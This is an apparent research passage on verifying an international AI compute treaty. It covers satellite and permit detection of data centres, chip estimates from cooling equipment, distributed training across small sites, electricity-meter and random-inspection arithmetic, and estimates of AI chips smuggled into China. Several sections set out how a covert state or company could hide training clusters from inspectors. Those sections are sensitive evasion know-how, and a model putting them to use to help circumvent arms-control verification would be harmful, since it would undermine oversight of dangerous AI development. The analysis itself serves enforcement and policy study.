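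From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, so the researchers identify it by three kinds of equipment. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it typically appears as a grey slab with metal frames and cables, but in China and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, a building often covers it. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 show land clearing and new roofs, but the researchers need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

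Permits can give details that the images can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their capacity is a clue to the site's size, though the largest AI data centres increasingly have less backup power. Permit applications for gas turbines can include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Permits would be far less useful for detecting cheating by a government, because it controls its own permit offices and could withhold or falsify the documents.

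Satellite images provide evidence about a data centre that doesn't depend on its owner's honesty. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst compared the company Khazna's announcements with images of its construction site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

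Outsiders have also detected a permit breach from the air. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A treaty inspectorate would do similar work at a declared site, where it would know the location and could compare the equipment with a list.

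Finding an unknown site is much harder. The same analyst considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to the task and warns that even data centres of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too generic to identify unless their location is already known. The best time to find one is during construction, because a large site takes 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation and changes the landscape throughout. Images of the bare foundations can even show where the rows of server racks will stand. Commercial archives keep old images, so inspectors could look back at the construction of sites built before there was a treaty to evade.

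### How much of the world's compute is on the map

In early 2025, public data revealed the location of only a small part of the world's AI compute. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, mainly from company announcements, existing lists and web searches, and estimated that it covered 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. The gaps were uneven. Epoch AI's *Coverage* puts the share included at 43 percent for Meta, less than 4 percent for Google's own chips and about 2 percent for the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

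Epoch AI then began to use satellite images systematically. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented the first results in November 2025, covering 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 17 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten report coverage of 15 percent, which is close to the launch figure, but coverage had reached 26 percent (5.2 of 20.2 million) by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent across 86 sites in September, and its estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46 percent.

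The last figure has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, so outsiders are unsure both how much they have missed and where it is. But the rise from about a sixth to nearly half in 13 months suggests that a lack of effort and money limited earlier coverage more than secrecy did. Outsiders can also assess Chinese sites. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

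Most of the unmapped half is probably not hidden. The project prioritises large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many data centres below 100 MW attract no press coverage, and some governments do not publish permits online. Some chips in the sales total have not yet reached a data centre. The absence of a company's chips from the map is therefore not evidence that the company concealed them. The share of chips mapped also does not show how well the method would work against concealment, because the owners of the mapped sites had little reason to hide them and often advertised them.

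### From cooling equipment to a number of chips

Once researchers have found a site, they can estimate its size from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment has to remove that heat. Epoch AI's researchers compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and diameter of the fans, together with the floor space of the unit, indicate how much heat it can remove. They then calculate

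**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power one chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW by standard conversions. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

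Such a close match is unusual luck or good calibration, because the specifications allow the true cooling capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In practice, errors have been smaller: in two cases where the researchers learned the true capacity, their estimates were almost exactly right, and in others the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. But they had adjusted the model partly to fit those reference values, so the comparison is not an independent test. They expect four in five estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

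The larger mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They also usually have to guess the chip type from what they know of the owner's purchases.

If an estimate can be off by a factor of two, a site that researchers put at 100,000 H100-equivalents could contain anywhere from 50,000 to 200,000. Its owner could declare 100,000 chips and keep another 100,000 in the same building, and a satellite image would be consistent with either total. Outside estimates can show that a declaration is badly wrong, but inspectors must go inside to check one closely.

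### The size at which each method fails

Koopmanschap and Barten judged how well the main detection methods would work on sites of four sizes. In the table below, the first word in each cell applies if the owner makes no effort to hide the site, and the second if the owner actively hides it.

| Method | What it needs | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | no cooperation | works / partly | works / fails | fails / fails | fails / fails |
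| Aircraft and drones | access to airspace | works / partly | works / fails | partly / fails | fails / fails |
| Electricity monitoring | help from utilities | works / partly | partly / fails | partly / fails | fails / fails |

Another option is to gather information from sales records, building permits, company documents and informants, and by tracking where researchers work. The access needed varies by source. This information can reveal who owns chips even when the building that houses them looks ordinary, but small sites are harder to find this way because they employ fewer people and leave fewer documents.

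Satellite detection is the first method to fail as data centres get smaller, because smaller sites use less distinctive cooling. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 MW of heat. At this scale, owners install large water-cooled chillers or rows of tall cooling towers on the ground, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have such equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. But the country has several million small commercial buildings, so more than 100,000 of them have a tower of some kind. Analysts would therefore also have to recognise the unusual size of the array.

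A site with 1,000 H100s gives off about 1 MW of heat, which air-cooled chillers can handle. These chillers are long metal boxes, also used by hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, the kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Sixteen H100s could share an office's air conditioning.

The evidence for a threshold at 10 MW is thin. It comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. In a real search, false alarms would matter as much as missed sites. If a program examined a million large buildings and wrongly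 flagged 1 percent, inspectors would have to check 10,000 buildings that were not data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst regards automated detection as still mainly conceptual, partly because it needs so many training images.

Aircraft can photograph a site from the side, in enough detail to show features a few centimetres across. The photographs help to classify the equipment at a site with 1,000 chips, but not at one with 100, which looks ordinary from outside. A state can also refuse entry to foreign aircraft, and a government with a large secret site has the most reason to do so.

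Electricity monitoring involves looking for a large load that stays constant day and night. A 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A data centre with 100 H100s draws 100 kW, which makes it hard to distinguish from millions of businesses that run refrigerators or other machines around the clock.

Thermal satellites detect heat, and Wasil and colleagues include them among the methods that a state could use without anyone's permission. The company SatVu launched one called HotSat-2 in March 2026, with pixels as small as 3.5 metres across. A 2,000-square-metre building that gives off 10 MW releases 5 kilowatts per square metre, about five times what strong midday sun delivers, so it should be easy to spot. Thermal images could also show whether a known site is running, which ordinary images rarely reveal. A 12-metre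 shipping container would be only three or four pixels long and less than one wide. Even if an analyst noticed it, its heat would look like that from the back of a supermarket. No published trial has tested how well HotSat-2 finds data centres.

Other detection methods are little help in finding data centres. A training run's heavy data traffic stays on the site's internal network, where outsiders can't observe it. Instruments that detect vibrations, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspected site but can't search a whole country. They are most useful for underground sites, which cameras can't see.

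All these thresholds will shift as chips improve, because the methods detect heat and electricity, while a treaty limits computing power. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW of IT power, or about 0.44 kilowatts each, compared with 1.2 today. At 0.44 kilowatts each, a 10 MW building would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, so satellites that can find 10,000 now might miss 20,000 then.

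### If the owner hides the site

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what inspectors can find if nobody is deliberately hiding anything. Allowing for concealment, they conclude that nobody can fully rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They call the uncertainty large, and they did not study concealment in depth.

Cooling equipment is the best clue to a data centre in satellite images, but some existing buildings suggest how an owner might keep it from revealing the site. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can contain tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon did not choose the design to deceive anyone. Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space, but an owner who valued secrecy could spread the chips out more. An owner could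 also move into a large factory that already has cooling towers, as many factories do, so the towers would reveal little.

Hiding a site from one detection method can expose it to another. An owner who generates electricity on the site won't appear in the utility's records, but gas turbines have tall exhaust stacks that analysts can recognise, as at Colossus. Inspectors who combine satellite images with electricity data will therefore have fewer suspicious buildings to visit than if they used either alone. A site with 100,000 H100s also contains about $3 billion worth of chips at 2025 prices, and the sellers, builders and technicians all know something about it, though a smaller site involves fewer of these people.

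In *Is a pause enforceable*, their summary on the forum LessWrong, Koopmanschap and Barten infer that a pause in AI development seems enforceable if a prohibited training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is too optimistic if the opponent is patient. On Parshall's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 740 days, nearly eight times the estimate for GPT-5. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need 19,800, which an owner could split between a few buildings, each below the threshold, if low-communication training did not waste too much of the work. With chips as efficient as those in Epoch AI's projection for Omaha in 2028, all 19,800 H100-equivalents would draw less than 9 MW and could fit in one building that satellites might miss.

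## Finding small hidden clusters through electricity use and inspections

Analysts can find large data centres in satellite images, but a covert project could avoid needing one by dividing its chips among many ordinary buildings. Until recently that was impractical, because computers that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. Each computer processes its share of the training data and calculates a gradient, a list of corrections to the model's parameters. In ordinary training, the computers must combine their gradients after every step before any of them can start the next. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way over internet connections.

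### Training one model at many sites

Low-communication training makes the exchanges rare and small. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. A run proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
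3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting copy, and compresses the result.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting copy, so that all of them hold the same model again, and the next round begins.

If a round has 50 steps, the sites exchange data one-fiftieth as often as in ordinary training. Compressing the updates reduces the traffic further. At two bytes per parameter, an update for a model with 72 billion parameters is 144 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Compressed 146-fold, it would take about 80 seconds. However, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation.

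Sebastian Stich analysed occasional averaging in 2019, before DiLoCo, under the name local SGD. Douillard and colleagues published an improved version of DiLoCo, Streaming DiLoCo, in 2025. Clark describes its three changes in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 398*: the sites exchange the parameters in portions, continue training while they do so, and send the updates as 4-bit numbers. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, lets sites use different kinds of chips, and the run continues if some of them fail.

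Developers have tested such methods on increasingly large models. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters. Consilience, with 40 billion, was the largest distributed run when Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* reported it. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (2026) described a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. About 20 participants each contributed eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so each participant's hardware was only slightly above the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Rahman estimates that the run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly half the draft's training limit but only about a two-thousandth of 10^27. As of May 2026, Rahman knew of no larger published run based on DiLoCo.

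Consumer hardware can also take part. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which 330 computers, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Their system also divides the model among the participants, so that none holds all of it. It was 63 percent as efficient as a data centre with H100s, even though computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require the inspectors' approval under the draft treaty. Because such a run continues when participants drop out, inspectors would not stop it by finding one site.

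### How many small sites a run needs

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to test whether a developer could exceed the proposed training limits with small sites alone. The imagined developer is well funded, keeps at most 16 H100-equivalents at each site, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second and trains for up to two years. The simulator calculates

**quality-adjusted compute = operations performed × η × χ**

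η is the share of the computation that remains useful after losses from infrequent exchanges, compression and drifting copies. The factor χ corrects for a model of the wrong size. A small site lacks the memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. A single large cluster could reach the same quality with fewer operations. The table gives the cheapest arrangement the simulator found for each training total, counted after the losses in η.

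| Training total, FLOP | Sites | Chips at each site | Quality-adjusted compute, FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 16 H100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 16 GH200 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 50 A100 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5, estimated) | 2,880 | 16 H100 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 16 H100 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

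Two sites are enough to exceed the draft treaty's training limit, and many companies could afford them. Larger runs become very wasteful. Going from 6.6 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP costs another $1.5 billion but improves the quality-adjusted figure by only about a tenth.

This work led MIRI to add the memory rule to its draft treaty. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters had relied on the limit of 25 gigabits per second for links between undeclared groups. They did so because developers considered slower links impractical for training. But the owner of a small group with a slower link could deny that the group belonged to a larger network. Under the memory rule, owners would have to declare the GH200 and A100 sites in the table. MIRI expects this to force a covert project to use five times as many sites and nearly double its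 cost. Rahman's later paper puts the extra cost at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

The estimates of how many sites large runs would need are uncertain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. Parshall modified the simulator, assumed connections ten times as fast, and found that 298 sites, rather than 4,706, would be enough for 10^26 FLOP under the same chip and memory limits. Faster connections probably explain part of the gap, since they cut the number of sites for 10^25 FLOP from 34 to 16 in Rahman's tests.

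### What electricity meters can reveal

Parshall's study of the American power grid considers a project that aims to perform 10^27 FLOP in two years. Its roughly 20,000 H100s, with their servers and cooling, would draw about 32 MW, the same as 26,000 homes. Only about fifty industrial sites, such as refineries, steel mills and chip factories, use enough electricity to keep that load below a fifth of the site's total. Inspectors could visit all of them, which gives the project a reason to split its chips across several sites.

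Even a group of 16 chips uses a noticeable amount of electricity. Each H100 needs about 1 kW, including its share of the server's power, and cooling adds about 60 percent, so the group draws about 26 kW day and night. A typical American home averages 1.2 kW, so homes are very unlikely hiding places. On a commercial meter, a utility can check the average load and the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while chips that train around the clock have one close to 1. About 85 percent of American commercial meters record the necessary data at least hourly. Utilities can also measure the load on about 200,000 feeders, the lines that carry power from local substations to customers.

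A group with its own meter would therefore stand out. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. Few buildings that average more than 50 kW have load factors above 0.9. The share was 0.8 percent in a sample of metered buildings and 0.002 percent in a model of the national stock. If those shares held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 20 to 7,500 to check.

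Utilities already run similar searches. In Sacramento, California, the utility reported customers to the police if they averaged more than 3.8 kW, which suggested indoor cannabis growing. In British Columbia, growers stole about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much power as 16 chips. The utility BC Hydro installed smart meters and later compared the power entering each feeder with the amount its customers paid for, and theft fell by more than 80 percent. But that comparison detects only stolen electricity, so it would miss a covert project that pays its bills.

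Training also makes the electricity load rise and fall with each training step. In tests on recordings from two campus grids, Parshall could often detect this pattern close to the building, but less reliably further up the grid. The method is not ready for a national search, because at one false alarm a day per feeder line, 200,000 lines would produce six million false alarms a month.

A group of chips is difficult to find when it draws power behind the meter of a larger electricity user. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice the extra load if it made up a fifth or more of the host's consumption. The next table shows how many American sites are large enough to hide groups of different sizes. The counts for 128, 1,024 and 2,048 chips follow from the paper's inspection figures.

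| H100s in the group | Load | Smallest possible host | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 32 MW | 160 MW | about 50 |
| 2,048 | 3.3 MW | 16 MW | 700 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 MW | 8 MW | 1,700 |
| 128 | 205 kW | 1 MW | 21,200 |
| 16 | 26 kW | 128 kW | 235,000 |

### How many random inspections it takes

Meter data can't distinguish the hosts that hide chips from the rest, but inspectors can visit some of them at random. Suppose that k of N possible hosts contain covert chips. One random visit misses with probability 1 − k/N, and n independent visits all miss with probability (1 − k/N)^n. The chance of finding at least one group is therefore

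**P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n**

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group, (1 − k/N)^n must equal 0.05. When k/N is small, ln(1 − k/N) is close to −k/N, so n is about ln(20) × N/k, or **3N/k**. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 131 groups of 16 chips if memory is no obstacle. With 235,000 possible hosts, inspectors would have to make about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years.

Parshall's figure is slightly lower, 2,649 a year, because inspectors would not return to a host they had already checked. Avoiding repeat visits matters more when there are few covert sites. If there is only one, inspectors need to visit 95 percent of the hosts once, while the simple formula gives three times as many visits as there are hosts. The exact number is N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)), where N is the number of hosts and k is the number of covert sites.

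| H100s in each group | 10^27 FLOP: groups / visits a year | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 12 / 77 | 1 / 329 | 1 / 329 |
| 128 | 174 / 181 | 18 / 1,627 | 2 / 8,239 |
| 16 | 1,313 / 267 | 131 / 2,649 | 13 / 24,112 |

Smaller groups of chips can be hidden at more sites, but a covert project also needs more groups. The search becomes harder only if the number of possible hosts (N) grows faster than the number of covert groups (k). At a training limit of 10^27 FLOP, reducing the group size from 2,048 chips to 16 multiplies N by about 340 and k by about 110, so inspectors need only 3.5 times as many visits. Lowering the limit makes the search much harder, because it reduces k and leaves N unchanged. With groups of 16 chips, lowering it from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP increases the required visits 90-fold. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency OSHA makes about 30,000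 inspections a year.

Random inspection is impractical at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Two groups of 16 chips are enough for a run of that size, so inspectors would have to check 78 percent of the possible hosts, or about 182,000 sites, before the run ended.

A covert project can use fewer chips by running for longer, but this gives it little advantage against random inspections. A project that takes twice as long needs about half as many sites, but inspectors have twice as long to find them, so the number of visits needed each year stays about the same as long as the project has more than a few sites. An inefficient project is easier to find because it needs more sites. If a run of 10^26 FLOP really needed the 4,706 sites in Rahman's simulation, about 75 visits a year would be enough.

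Parshall estimates that under the draft's memory rule, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need 33,838 groups of 16 chips, or more than half a million H100s. Ten visits a year would then give a 95 percent chance of finding one group. A state that could equip its chips with more memory would need only the 1,313 groups in the table. The rule makes almost no difference at 10^25 FLOP, where a covert project would need 15 groups with the rule and 13 without.

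These estimates favour the inspectors by assuming that they know the size of the groups they are looking for, that every visit to the right host succeeds, and that utilities notice any load above a fifth of the host's consumption. If inspectors don't know the size, Parshall estimates that they need 804 visits a year at 10^27 FLOP, 6,748 at 10^26 and 39,966 at 10^25. If half the visits to covert sites fail, the numbers generally double. A simple test on monthly electricity data missed 17 to 26 percent of groups above the one-fifth threshold, and adding the missed sites to the search would roughly double the visits again. For 10^26 FLOP, if inspectors know that the groups have 16 chips, failed visits and missed sites together would bring the total to about 10,000 visits a year, still a third of OSHA's total.

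A greater problem is that the study assumes honest meter data. That is reasonable if a government is looking for a private company's chips, but a government that cheats can falsify its utilities' records. Without any records, foreign inspectors would have to choose sites at random from all 5.9 million commercial buildings, and the search for 131 groups would take about 67,000 visits a year. The formula also works only if inspectors may visit any site they choose. If military bases are exempt, a state can put its chips there, and random visits elsewhere will never find them. Parshall leaves out sites that generate electricity off the grid and counts only American hosts. China's industry uses several times as much electricity as America's, so it probably offers more hosts for large groups.

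Finding a group of chips also doesn't prove a violation. Sixteen H100s are legal under the draft treaty unless inspectors can show that they belong to a larger network. If the cluster limit were 1,000 chips, a group of 1,000 would be legal on the same condition. If it were 100,000, all 20,000 chips needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP could legally be kept in one undeclared building. A lower limit therefore makes large groups illegal in themselves, though inspectors would have to search somewhat longer for smaller ones.

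### Leads from insiders, purchases and intelligence

Inspectors need far fewer visits if someone tells them where to look. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work better against dispersed training than against training in a single secure building, because dispersed training involves more people. These include the hosts' owners and employees, the electricians who install the equipment, and repair workers, since Parshall estimates that each group of 16 chips needs about one repair visit a year.

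The inspection formula also applies to informants. If each of m insiders independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^m. That gives 10 percent for ten insiders, 63 percent for 100 and 95 percent for 300. The 1 percent is illustrative, and a state could make it much smaller by selecting loyal staff. MIRI argues that a covert network would have tens of thousands of sites, too many to keep secret. That number of sites fits a run of 10^27 FLOP under the memory rule, but a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two sites and perhaps a handful of trusted people.

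Governments can encourage people to report secret training runs by offering rewards. Rahman proposes a scheme similar to that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial offences between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Such schemes are rated highly effective against private developers but weak against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach or protect people inside another country's secret project.

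Purchases can also provide leads. A private company in a market economy would struggle to hide the $441 million of hardware needed to match Llama 3.1-405B, and the authorities could audit firms with unexplained spending. The $1.6 million needed for 10^24 FLOP would attract much less attention, and a government can hide larger sums in a secret budget.

Internet traffic is less useful for finding hidden clusters. If a run of 10^25 FLOP is split across sites, each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, which an ordinary American household connection can provide. Most traffic is also encrypted. A cap of 10 megabits per second would raise the number of sites needed from 34 to 3,082 and the cost to $2.8 billion, but governments would have to slow everyone's internet to enforce it. Caps on the links between racks in declared data centres are more practical.

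Inspectors can follow up a lead with a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Equipment or records there may expose the rest of the network. Rahman rates these inspections as moderately effective against both companies and states, and recommends visiting several suspected sites at once, because newer methods allow training to continue after losing a few sites. Under the MIRI draft, however, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection on its own territory.

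### The 1963 dispute over the number of inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections to allow when they negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. They never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

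Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. Inspections reassured the inspecting side but also gave it opportunities to spy on the other. The same conflict would arise in searches for hidden chips, because the facilities big enough to hide large groups of them include refineries and semiconductor factories, whose owners have secrets unrelated to AI.

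Quotas of that size would be useless for random visits. Seven visits a year would have less than a 1 percent chance of detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP, spread across groups of 16 chips, within two years. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. That many random visits would raise the chance to only 2 percent.

With good leads, the difference between three and seven challenge inspections a year becomes important. The Spanish utility Endesa found electricity theft in about 17 percent of its inspections in 2024. If a sixth of challenge inspections found a covert site, three a year would have a 66 percent chance of finding one within two years, and seven a year would have a 92 percent chance. Hidden chips are probably much rarer than stolen electricity, so inspectors would need excellent intelligence to match Endesa's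 rate.

Whether 66 percent is enough depends on what the other state expects to gain. Parshall uses a standard rule from the theory of inspections: a rational state cheats only if

**P(caught) × penalty < (1 − P(caught)) × gain**

A 66 percent chance of detection deters a state only if its gain from success is less than about twice the penalty. A 92 percent chance deters it even if the gain is nearly 12 times the penalty, and at 95 percent the limit is 19 times. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might value success even more highly, and then neither the Soviet nor the American figure would be high enough to deter it.

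In 1963, negotiators settled for banning only the nuclear tests they could detect without inspections. A similar compromise on computing power would set the cluster limit at about 10,000 chips, a size at which satellites can still find sites that nobody has tried to hide. The parties would then have to tolerate whatever a developer could train on smaller clusters, including several working together.

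## Chips smuggled into China despite export controls

Finding every hidden chip would protect a treaty only briefly if a party could keep buying new ones in secret. The best evidence on how well governments can stop such purchases comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. China never agreed to these controls, so American officials have had to enforce them without its help.

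### The controls from 2022 to late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters need a BIS licence to sell such chips to China, and BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Nvidia developed a compliant chip, the H20, and that China imported almost $18 billion worth before BIS restricted it in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

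In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it possible to export a stronger chip, Nvidia's H200, to China legally through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed that it would refuse such licences, but now considers each application. A seller may ship to China at most half as many units as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples first. Betz (2026) reported in November, in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in one quarter and then stopped shipping them.

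The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers data centres in any country that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Previously, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad without a licence.

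Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for rented computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Chips in linked data centres count together, much as they would in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The threshold therefore resembles a generous cluster limit for Chinese customers. On Parshall's assumptions, 760 H100s could do as much computation in 740 days as was used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

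### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one of the first estimates. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The researchers simulated two smuggling routes many times, using different plausible values. In the first, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries. In the second, a real cloud company acts as a front, buying large numbers from server builders or chip makers and sending some to China. The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered these data unreliable.

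Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a higher figure of more than 450,000 chips over 2024 and 2025 together, without naming its source. The figure most likely comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 report, which estimates 466,000. Adding the CNAS estimate for 2024 to an estimate for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar figure, 452,000, but this counts H100-equivalents, and the corresponding number of chips is only 378,000.

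The table gives the median of each estimate, with its 90 percent range in brackets. The totals are not exact sums, because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians.

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
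| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is higher in H100-equivalents than in chips because its researchers think about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation. The 663,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and a third of China's.

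### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. They first counted the chips that left legitimate trade:

**smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or unaccounted for. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so researchers reduced the number. To account for undetected smuggling, they guessed the share that is detected, with a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

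The guessed detection rate affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 80 percent implies a total of about 190,000, while 25 percent implies 600,000 and 10 percent implies 1.5 million. More court cases would not settle what the rate is, because they add to the known cases without showing how many remain unknown.

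The second method estimates the number of smuggled chips from the market inside China. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one sells in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. They then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The similarity of the two medians provides only limited reassurance, because both methods rely partly on the same newspaper investigations and both ranges span a factor of about ten.

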